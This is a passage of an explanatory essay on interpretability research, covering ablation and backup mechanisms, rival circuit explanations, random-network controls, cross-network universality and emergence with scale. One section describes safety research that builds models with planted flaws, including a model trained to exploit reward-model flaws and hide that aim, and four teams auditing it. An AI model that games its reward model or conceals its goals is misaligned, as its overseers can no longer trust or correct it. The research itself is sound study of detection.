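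When McGrath and colleagues ablated a layer, the damage was less than the loss of the layer's own contribution for most prompts and layers. It should have been at least as great, since later layers also lose information they might have used. After an attention layer was ablated, another attention layer further on often increased its contribution. Some late layers of neurons that normally lower the score of the most likely word also lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the loss.

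Suppose a layer contributes 10 points to the score of the right answer, but later layers make up 7 of them when it is removed. Removing (ablating) the layer then lowers the score by only 3 points, so it would seem less important than a layer that contributes 4 points and has no backup. An ablation that has no effect is even harder to interpret, because the part may do nothing, another part may replace it, or another part may cancel its output even when the network is intact.

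Geneticists know the problem well, since most yeast genes can be removed individually without killing the cell. Backups are useful to a cell because its parts sometimes fail. Nothing damages a language model's layers while people are using it, so it is puzzling that other layers compensate when one is removed. Researchers who had seen something similar in GPT-2 suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but DeepMind's model had been trained without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent may occasionally break a component during training, which would make backups useful.

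Layers also partly cancel one another's output in undamaged networks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined seven families of language models, in which each layer adds a list of numbers to a running total. In five of the families, what one layer adds points partly in the opposite direction to what the previous layer added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Two random directions in a model such as Llama 3.1 8B, which uses lists of 4,096 numbers, would typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero.

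This cancelling is learned. In one model, OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%. Patrawala and colleagues interpret this to mean that one layer produces candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. If they are right, a researcher who records from a single layer may find a feature that the next layer removes.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

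Backups also let different explanations fit the same evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A network receives an input of 0 or 1, and two internal parts, A and B, each copy it. The output is 1 if either copy is 1, so it always equals the input.

A researcher who looks for a circuit by removing everything else will find that A alone reproduces the behaviour. So does B alone, and so do both together. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. Stimulation does help. If the researcher forces one part to 1 while the input is 0, the three explanations predict different outputs:

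| Experiment | Actual output | Predicted by A alone | Predicted by B alone | Predicted by A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 0, B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation that includes both parts passes all four tests. But here the researcher knew which experiments to try. In a large network, a backup may operate only in some contexts, and nobody has a general way to find the experiments that would reveal it.

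Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations of networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

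Méloux and colleagues found many parts of the network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of a single part. They also started with a candidate algorithm and searched for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Two different algorithms passed with perfect scores, each matching more than one set of neurons.

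These results are a reason not to treat a circuit as the explanation of a behaviour merely because it passed the usual tests. They don't show how many rival explanations there are for a circuit in a large language model. Such a model has far more places where a rival could exist, but its behaviour is also much more complex than "exclusive or", so an explanation has more ways to fail. Even researchers who would accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the model need to know about rivals, since two explanations that agree on every input tested so far may disagree on the next one.

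### Structure in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to reflect the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 1,000 tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 will detect a response even when there is none.

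A network with random weights is the interpretability researcher's dead salmon, because it has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running every analysis on such networks too. If researchers make 100 random copies of a network, they can calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / 101

A small p means a random network would rarely produce such a good result. The smallest possible p here is about 0.01, which occurs when the trained network beats every copy.

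The paper applies this test to linear probes on BERT, an early language model from Google. Probes on every layer could tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones much better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. Probes for parts of speech did better than the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the words and random layers preserve it. A probe can therefore find it whether or not the network has computed anything.

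One positive result came from Pythia 160M. The researchers tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the model's activations for their names. The model's initial word representations already contained a good deal of geographic information. Random layers degraded it slightly, while trained layers improved it, and the difference was clear by the end of the model.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised versions of the same models. Another language model then described each feature, and they scored the description by how well it helped a model recognise where the feature was active. In the larger models, features from trained and random versions got similar scores.

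Features from the random models mostly responded to a single token, while those from the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that in the random models the autoencoders may be describing the structure of the text, which random layers largely preserve. If so, a high score doesn't show that the model had learned the feature.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. In some of their autoencoders, the features had to stay close to their random starting directions. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on a test of how understandable the features are, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.73 on a test of whether changing features edits the model's knowledge precisely, compared with 0.72 for ordinary ones. So a successful intervention does not show that the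 researcher has found the model's own units, much as Kamoun's genome editors can succeed without understanding the organism.

### What full access makes possible

Neural networks are much easier to experiment on than brains, which is the usual reply to comparisons with neuroscience. McGrath and colleagues observe that the difficulties are almost the opposite of those in most sciences. Researchers know every cause in a network exactly, can read all its activations at once and can run long series of interventions quickly, but the individual weights have no obvious meaning. Jonas and Kording had the same access to their simulated chip, so access alone is not enough to understand a system. It mainly helps by allowing follow-up experiments that biologists can't do.

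Compensation for damage is easier to measure in a neural network than in a brain. A stroke patient's brain may reorganise itself over months, and doctors cannot see how it would have worked without the stroke. When a researcher ablates a layer of a network, the weights don't change, and the intact version is still there to compare. The researcher can also remove one part while holding every other part at the value it had in the intact network. McGrath and colleagues used this method to separate a layer's own contribution from the response of later layers, so they could measure the compensation even though it still occurred.

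Controls are also easier to run on neural networks than on animals. Neuroscientists cannot make a hundred copies of a mouse, each with a randomly rewired brain, but some randomised versions of a network take no more computation than running the network once. An experimenter can also repeat a test on exactly the same network, without noise, fatigue or damage from the previous test.

Researchers can also test their methods where they already know the answer, as Lazebnik's mathematics teacher once advised him to do. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) recommends that neuroscientists do this with artificial networks, which they can observe and manipulate perfectly. Interpretability researchers need systems that they understand better than an ordinary trained network. The artificial data that Korznikov and colleagues made served this purpose,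 and their results showed that the choice of method matters. In a test where some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered 9% of the features or less, while the fourth recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, the fourth type recovered nearly all of them and the other three almost none. All four reconstructed the data reasonably well, so checking reconstruction alone would not have revealed the poor recovery.

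A network whose algorithm is known would be a stricter test. AI models passed such a test when they decompiled Astra's Breakout network, but that network has a tidy design, so a method that works on it may still fail on a network that gradient descent has filled with small weights and backup mechanisms.

Even with full access to a network, researchers have to choose which parts to ablate, and in which combinations. If single ablations mislead because of backups, the natural next step is to ablate pairs. A computer could test all of the processor's roughly 6 million pairs of transistors, but the 30 million features in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku make about 450 trillion pairs, and a backup may involve more than two features. Researchers therefore need a hypothesis about what the network is doing before they can choose their experiments. Jonas and Kording made the same point about the processor.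 They could have searched it for adders if they had known it contained any.

A biologist can learn about mice in general by testing a thousand of them, because the mice vary. Testing a thousand perfect copies of one network doesn't provide that variety, so the researcher has still studied only one individual.

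## Do findings about one network hold for others?

A medical student who dissects one human heart learns where the valves are in almost everyone's, because people inherited the heart's layout from common ancestors. Pigs inherited a similar layout from ancestors they share with us, so surgeons can replace a patient's valve with one from a pig. Species can also resemble each other without inheriting the resemblance, which biologists call convergent evolution. Dolphins descend from land mammals, but they have streamlined bodies like sharks because water slows both animals in the same way.

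Two networks trained from separate random starts have inherited nothing from each other, so a finding about one will hold for the other only if something else makes them alike. The third claim in *Zoom In* was universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features and circuits. To show why it mattered, Olah and colleagues imagined a world where each species' cells had completely different proteins and organelles (cell parts such as the nucleus). Biologists there might give up on studying cells in general and focus on a few important species. Without universality, interpretability researchers would be in the same position, and would have to hope that the models they chose "stop changing every year". If the hypothesis were true in its strongest form, they could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it on each new network.

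### The same detectors in several networks

In 2020 the evidence for universality came from two kinds of feature that Olah and colleagues had seen in several image networks. The networks had different architectures, and some had been trained on photographs of places rather than objects. One kind was curve detectors, which the researchers had tested thoroughly in InceptionV1. The other was high-low frequency detectors, which respond when one side of a small patch is finely detailed and the other is smooth.

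"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" called its evidence for universality, the claim that different networks learn the same features and circuits, "anecdotal". Earlier studies had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but correlated neurons need not detect the same thing. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will be active on many of the same photographs. To establish universality, researchers would have to identify what each feature responds to in each network, then check that the same pattern of weights produces it.

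*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of fifteen neurons in one layer of InceptionV1 that respond where fine detail meets a smooth area, as in a picture of a sharply focused hummingbird against a blurred background. The weights show that each detector combines two groups of earlier neurons, one that responds to fine detail and one that responds to smooth areas. It adds up the first group on one side of the patch of the image it covers and the second group on the other. The next layer uses the result mainly to find the edges of objects.

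The researchers found similar detectors in three other networks, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. They also examined the weights in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and another version of Inception, and found the same two components in the same arrangement. The matching weights are better evidence than a correlation because they concern a circuit as well as a feature. But all these networks apply small filters across a photograph, and the detectors are in early layers, where each unit takes input from only a small patch. There may be few useful things to compute from a small patch, and many more ways to recognise a dog or plan a rhyme.

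### A counterpart in mice

Olah and colleagues had not expected to find high-low frequency detectors, and neuroscientists had not described them in animals. Olah and colleagues wrote that if biologists found a feature in a brain after it had been discovered in a network, that would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors were a candidate.

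Six years later, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) described something close to it. The researchers showed mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the first area of the cortex to process vision. Overnight, they trained a network to predict each neuron's response and used it to design 20 images per neuron. These images differed as much as possible, but the network predicted that each would activate the neuron at least 85% as strongly as its best image. When the same mice saw these images, the neurons responded on average 75% as strongly as they did to the best image.

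Many neurons responded to an area with two parts, one that required a fixed pattern and one where any piece of a particular texture would do. In about 77% of a random sample of neurons, the texture part responded best to finer detail than the fixed part did. Ding and colleagues write that this "closely parallels" the detectors in artificial networks, and suggest that both may help to find boundaries. Andreas Tolias, a co-author, said in an announcement from the University of Göttingen that separating an object from its background requires exactly this kind of signal.

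The match between the mouse neurons and InceptionV1's detectors is loose, since the neurons' tolerance for different pieces of texture was a new finding with no stated counterpart in InceptionV1. Ding and colleagues confirmed the two-part structure in live animals, but they tested the preference for boundaries only on the network that predicts the neurons' responses. Even so, because mice don't learn to see from photographs, the result rules out the explanation that the detectors merely reflect the blurred backgrounds that camera focus makes common in photographs.

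Olah has also pointed to a parallel with people. Neuroscientists had found cells in patients' brains that respond to a particular celebrity, such as Jennifer Aniston, whether the patient sees a photograph, a drawing or the written name. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah described a neuron that does the same for Spider-Man in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. The neuroscientists' discovery came first, so it was not a prediction from a network. CLIP may also have learned to connect names with pictures from the captions.

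### Do whole networks become more alike?

Checking features one at a time is slow, so other researchers compare entire layers by looking at which inputs each network treats as similar. A layer turns every image into a list of activations, and two images are neighbours if their lists are close. To compare two networks, a researcher can find an image's ten nearest neighbours in each network and count how many appear in both sets. If four match, the image scores 0.4, and the networks' score is the average over all images.

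*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) applied this measure to 78 image networks that differed in architecture, training data and objective. Networks that did well on a wide range of tasks agreed with one another more than weak networks did. The paper also compared image networks, which were given pictures from Wikipedia, with language models, which were given the pictures' captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbouring captions matched the image networks' neighbouring pictures, even though most of the image networks had trained without text.

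Huh and colleagues propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind both pictures and words. They named the hypothesis after Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall. They acknowledge that different senses carry different information, which may limit how far networks converge. Touch, for instance, conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

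*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can score higher on such comparisons without being more alike. Some measures give a positive score by chance, and this chance score grows with the number of activations in a layer relative to the number of images. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks many more chances of a lucky match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs to compare, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

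Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and repeat the whole analysis many times. The score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed becomes the new zero:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

The correction can reverse the order of two results. For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17, while a raw score of 0.35 with a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.32.

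Gröger and colleagues applied it to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its score fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a popular measure that compares all the similarities in a layer at once, but stayed near 0.85 on the measure based on shared neighbours. The models increasingly matched in which items they placed close together, but not in how close. Gröger and colleagues regard their weaker version of the original hypothesis, named after Plato's student Aristotle, as a refinement, since networks that matched in every respect would also share neighbours.

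*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison had changed two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, whereas the other measures are global and depend on them. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, it joins all the items into one tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts the links that two networks' trees share. This agreement also grew with the models' ability.

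When You and colleagues required distances to match as well, the trend flattened both for neighbours and for trees. They weighted each shared link by

exp(−|log a − log b| / τ)

where a and b are its lengths in the two networks and τ sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1 and less than 0.0001 for τ = 0.01. The strictest setting they used, τ = 0.0001, demands almost perfect agreement, so failing it means little. The tree is also less global than it sounds. It always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. The two studies disagree about scale, but both find that networks come to share relations between items much more than exact distances.

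That is useful, but it isn't yet universality in Olah's sense, because two networks could put the same photographs close together by different computations, just as two algorithms fitted the same small network in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues. Some findings about mechanisms also don't hold for every network. Patrawala and colleagues found layers that partly cancel one another's output in only five of the seven families of language models they examined.

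### Convergence or descent?

Training is the selective force behind any convergence. Huh and colleagues suggest that the more tasks a network is trained on, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) makes a related idea precise for language models by asking which distinctions a model must keep to predict as well as possible.

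Suppose a model reads equal amounts of text in two languages. After a certain string of letters, the next letter is "e" 90% of the time in one language and 10% of the time in the other, and otherwise it is "a". A model that distinguishes the languages can reach an average loss of 0.33. If a model lumps them together, its best prediction is a 50% chance for each letter, which gives a loss of 0.69. If the two languages had the same probabilities in every context, lumping them together would not raise the loss. Dalla Riva proves in general that a representation allows the best possible predictions exactly when it never merges situations that the training text distinguishes.

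Any two networks that predict perfectly must therefore keep the distinctions their shared data require. They need not keep any others, or arrange the ones they keep in the same way. The theorem describes the best possible result and doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will reach it. It also implies that a model can predict its training data perfectly and still fail on a later task that depends on a distinction the data never required.

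Convergent evolution follows the same pattern. Octopuses and humans both have eyes with a lens that focuses light on a retina, but their common ancestor had no such eye. In the human eye, nerve fibres run in front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which creates a blind spot. In the octopus eye, they run behind the retina, so there is no blind spot. The physics of light explains why both eyes have a lens, but it doesn't determine where the nerve fibres run. All other vertebrates have the blind spot too, because species also inherit details that serve no purpose.

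The "problem" that drives convergence in networks includes the training data, and many developers use much the same web pages. *Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence for convergence but argues that the models converge on a statistic of which things occur together in the data, which need not be Plato's reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the shared target is. If models converge mainly on patterns in web data, a finding may carry over well between chatbots but poorly to a network trained on, say, recordings of whales.

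Some networks do have ancestors. When developers adapt a published model for a new purpose, they start from its weights, so the new model inherits both its circuits and its accidental features. Training one model on another's output can also pass on accidental traits, as Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and removed any lists that broke a strict format. They then trained another copy of the same original model on the remaining lists. Before this training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time. Afterwards, it did so more than 60% of the time. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different originals.

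A weaker, unplanned form of inheritance occurs because text written by models ends up on the web and in later training data, as Dalla Riva notes. This complicates the search for universality, because researchers who find the same feature in two related models shouldn't count it as two independent discoveries, just as a biologist wouldn't conclude that the hands of chimpanzees and humans evolved independently.

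### Model organisms

Biologists concentrate on a few species, such as the fruit fly, that are cheap to keep and quick to breed. Thousands of laboratories share tools and results for these species. OpenAI borrowed the idea in 2020 for *Microscope*, a website with pictures of what activates each neuron in the important layers of eight image networks, which it called "model organisms". If someone claimed that a certain neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector, anyone could follow a link and look at all three neurons.

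Dalla Riva's "laboratory organism" is a tiny language model based on Karpathy's *microgpt* and trained on translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*. It is useful because it is small enough for him to compute every quantity in the theory and check the theorem against the model.

In AI safety, "model organism" has another meaning. Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues proposed in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023) that researchers train models to have a harmful trait, such as deceiving their developers, so that they can study how it works and test ways of detecting or removing it. These models are more like mice that geneticists engineer to develop tumours than like fruit flies.

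Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built such a model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The researchers gave a language model documents describing 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five, which suggests it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models. They also trained it not to reveal this aim.

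Four teams who didn't know about the aim then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the aim. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The experiment shows that an audit can succeed, but the teams' answers could be checked only because somebody already knew the aim. It is harder to tell whether the same methods would work on a model that had picked up a bad aim by accident.

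### From the laboratory to the wild

Biologists have good reasons for applying results from flies to people. Flies and humans share ancestors, and about three quarters of the genes known to cause human disease have a recognisable counterpart in the fly. Researchers have tested some of these counterparts directly. In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory in Basel took a mouse gene for eye development and switched it on in the parts of fly larvae that normally become legs, wings and antennae. The flies grew extra eyes there, and these were fly eyes, so the mouse gene had started the fly's own programme for making them.

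Shared ancestry doesn't guarantee that a result found in one species will hold in another. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe limb defects in thousands of children around 1960, does not usually cause them in mice. Biologists therefore test a result in several species, and drug developers eventually have to test their drugs in people.

A model organism with a planted trait may be nearly identical to the AI model that people use, which is a strong reason to think findings about it are relevant. But the planted trait may differ from one learned in ordinary training. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, documents stated the invented flaws outright, and the three successful teams could search those documents. If a model learned to please its reward model in ordinary training, there might be no document that described the flaw.

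A trait added at the end of training may also be unusually easy to detect. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared models before and after training on a single narrow subject. The activations differed even on the first few words of unrelated text, and adding that difference to the model's activations made it write about the subject. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the trace. A detection method that relies on such traces could do very well on model organisms but miss a trait that developed gradually alongside everything else a model learned.

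Researchers can reduce this gap by creating conditions in which a bad trait might arise by itself, for example by rewarding a model on tasks where cheating earns a higher score. But they then know less about what trait they have produced, and that knowledge was the main advantage of planting one. A method that finds both kinds of trait would deserve more trust than one tested only on planted traits, much as a drug that works in mice and monkeys is more likely to work in people than one tested only in mice.

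### Language models as organisms for studying people

Some neuroscientists use the term "model organism" in the opposite direction, for AI systems that could help them study the brain. Vision researchers can experiment on mice and monkeys, but no other animal has human language. In a statement published in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko calls language models a "candidate model organism" for language. Her group has found similarities between the models' activations and people's brain activity as they process language. Among other things, she proposes damaging circuits in a model and comparing its errors with those of patients who have lost some of their language after a brain injury.

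Such a comparison depends on convergence, whereas the fruit fly's relies on shared ancestry. Training the models on text that people wrote makes convergence more likely. The same collection also warns that current models are implausible accounts of how children develop, since infants learn a language from far fewer words and with the help of other senses and other people. A damaged model might therefore reproduce a patient's errors for reasons unrelated to the patient's brain. One way to check would be to use the damaged model to predict errors that nobody has yet looked for, and then test patients for them.

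## Does emergence make AI behaviour unpredictable?

Developers need findings about one model to hold for its successor, which is usually larger. If size alone can bring new abilities, tests of today's model may reveal little about the next one. Researchers call such abilities emergent, a word with at least four meanings in writing about AI:

- Nobody programmed the behaviour. This is true of almost everything a trained network does, including things everybody expected, such as its command of grammar.
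- Nobody predicted it. This depends on who was guessing and what they knew, so it describes people as much as models.
- It appears suddenly as models get larger.
- The system has many parts, but a few new variables describe it so well that most facts about the parts no longer matter. This is the strict sense. A gas has a temperature and a pressure, for example, though no single molecule has either.

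A property can be emergent in the strict sense without being sudden or surprising. The pressure in a tyre, for example, rises steadily as someone pumps in air. Pressure also makes the air's behaviour easier to predict, because we can use it without tracking individual molecules.

### More is different

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) objected to the view that only physicists who search for fundamental laws do fundamental work. He accepted that all matter obeys those laws, but denied that someone who knew them could use them to work out chemistry, biology and psychology.

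His simplest example is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen slips through the base and turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. A similar molecule twice as heavy does this at a tenth of the rate, and nobody has seen an even heavier one do it. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never turn inside out, and living things make them with only one handedness. The same laws govern all these molecules, but a lasting handedness appears only in the larger ones.

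Anderson's most striking example is superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some very cold materials. Physicists discovered it in the laboratory and worked backwards to an explanation, which they found only 30 years after they knew all the laws it required. Anderson expected this to be the usual order. He thought analysing a known phenomenon was often fruitful, but predicting one from its parts was nearly impossible.

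In 2022 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt applied Anderson's slogan to AI. He argued that models would keep doing new kinds of things as they grew, so forecasters who extend past trends should expect some of those trends to break. He counted gradual changes as emergent too, though much of the later research concentrated on sudden ones.

### Abilities that appear with scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper lists dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems over a wide range of sizes, then improved sharply at 13 billion weights. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion weights did no better than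 guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better.

Such results can mislead experts. In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later passed the test without the major redesign they had proposed.

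A model's abilities also depend on factors other than its size. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance and GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model's chance p of getting each token right rises smoothly as the model grows. If an answer has L tokens and counts only when all of them are right, then

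accuracy ≈ p^L

This treats errors in different tokens as independent. They are not, but the formula still reproduces the shape of the published curves. For an answer of ten tokens it gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy per token has learned a great deal, but its score on whole answers rises by only 11 points, while improving from 90% to 99% adds 55 points. Small tests make the improvement look even more sudden. At 60% accuracy per token, a model gets about 0.6% of whole answers right, so it will more often than not score zero on a test with 100 questions.

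Large gaps between the model sizes tested also exaggerate how suddenly abilities appear. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite scores on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If the answers have three digits and the errors are independent, the models got about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. Digit accuracy then rose by 21 points when model size roughly doubled and by another 50 when it grew thirteenfold, so the gain per doubling was larger between the two smaller models.

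Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. The jumps disappeared after they rescored the same answers by the number of tokens that would have to change to make each one right. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. They could produce jumps through their choice of score, for instance by giving an image network credit only if it read every digit in a set correctly.

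"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" concluded that some claimed emergent abilities were mirages, but explicitly did not rule out real ones. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that in six of their tasks, loss on the correct answers improved while the score stayed flat. But they pointed out that this didn't let anyone predict when the score would start to rise.

### Jumps that survive a better score

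All-or-nothing scores are often the ones people care about. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a nearly correct password doesn't work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this objection and adds that researchers may be choosing smooth measures only after they have seen a jump and know what to look for. A smooth curve drawn afterwards can explain the jump, but it would have helped predict it only if someone had thought to draw it earlier.

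Some jumps also persist under continuous scores. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on twelve tests, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, models did no better than chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. (The figure depends on the data and on how the text is split into tokens, so it would differ for another developer.)

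For MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the right option, which can change gradually, and still found the threshold. Another continuous measure, the Brier score, did improve earlier. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower scores are better. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. On questions with four options, a model that guesses at random with complete confidence averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% gets 0.75. This weakens one of Schaeffer and colleagues' arguments, which relied on jumps disappearing under the Brier score.

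Chance in training also makes abilities harder to predict. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examines models that differ only in their random starting point. When tested on adding numbers longer than those in their training data, the models fell into two clusters, even under a continuous score. Making a model larger may therefore raise its chance of learning an ability, rather than improve the ability gradually. Averaging many such models gives a smooth curve, but a developer who can afford only one large training run gets a single model that could fall into either cluster.

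According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the choice of score explains some reported jumps, but researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores and internal activity during single training runs. It is unclear which changes in behaviour reflect new mechanisms inside the model.

### Forecasting the next model

A jump is less worrying if someone can see it coming. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to do this for some abilities. They took models that could only guess at a task and trained them further on examples of it. With this help, the ability appeared in weaker models, and more examples made it appear in weaker ones still. The researchers described each curve by

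score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's loss on general text, B is the score from guessing, A is how fast the score improves and E is the loss at which improvement starts. They measured how E changed as they used fewer examples, then extended the trend down to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt. On four standard tests, the predicted E was within 0.1 of the true value. In some cases, the forecast needed only models trained with a quarter of the computation at which the ability appeared.

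The method requires someone to suspect the ability and have examples of it. People outside OpenAI appear not to have had a test ready for Astra's skill at writing other networks' weights, so they could not have used this method to foresee it.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes another method, PassUntil, which tries to get more information from weak models by measuring success rates so low that an ordinary test would record them as zero. Later training makes otherwise similar models perform very differently, so *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) forecasts the best score developers can reach with a given amount of computation.

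Forecasts for individual tasks are still unreliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. Some of the other 28 showed sudden leaps in performance, but on the rest, larger models did worse, scores rose and fell, results were too noisy, or there was no trend. Experimental details also mattered. Scores on one test of common sense rose and fell in that study but followed a clean trend in another, which used, for example, a different number of answer choices.

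*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports success in predicting when an ability will appear during an individual training run. One example is the mechanism that lets language models continue a repeated phrase. Researchers know what develops in a network before this mechanism does, so they can watch for that earlier sign. For most abilities that worry people, they know of no such sign. The paper recommends training comparison models in which the ability cannot develop, to check that a warning system doesn't give false alarms. This is expensive for the largest models, which developers typically train only once.

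### Emergence as a simpler description

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who study complex systems, think most of this dispute is about the wrong thing. In their view, a capability isn't emergent just because it is surprising or appears suddenly. A computer program may suddenly start working when a programmer adds the last line, but nobody would call the result emergent.

They ask whether a system has reorganised itself so that a shorter description can predict it. Engineers can build bridges without quantum mechanics because such a description exists for steel. Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, and expect at least some of them to hold in any real case:

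- Adding more parts produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- The system changes phase, as water does when it freezes, and the new phase has its own description.
- The system uses compressed representations internally.
- It finds a new set of basic elements, a kind of alphabet, for encoding regularities.
- What it learns on one task helps it with different tasks.

A snowflake gets its complex shape from simple molecules that follow simple rules. A language model, by contrast, takes in an enormous amount of structure from human text, and training adjusts every weight individually. Krakauer and colleagues call the first case "knowledge-out" and the second "knowledge-in". If training copied the text's structure into the weights piece by piece, the model could be very capable without having any simpler internal description.

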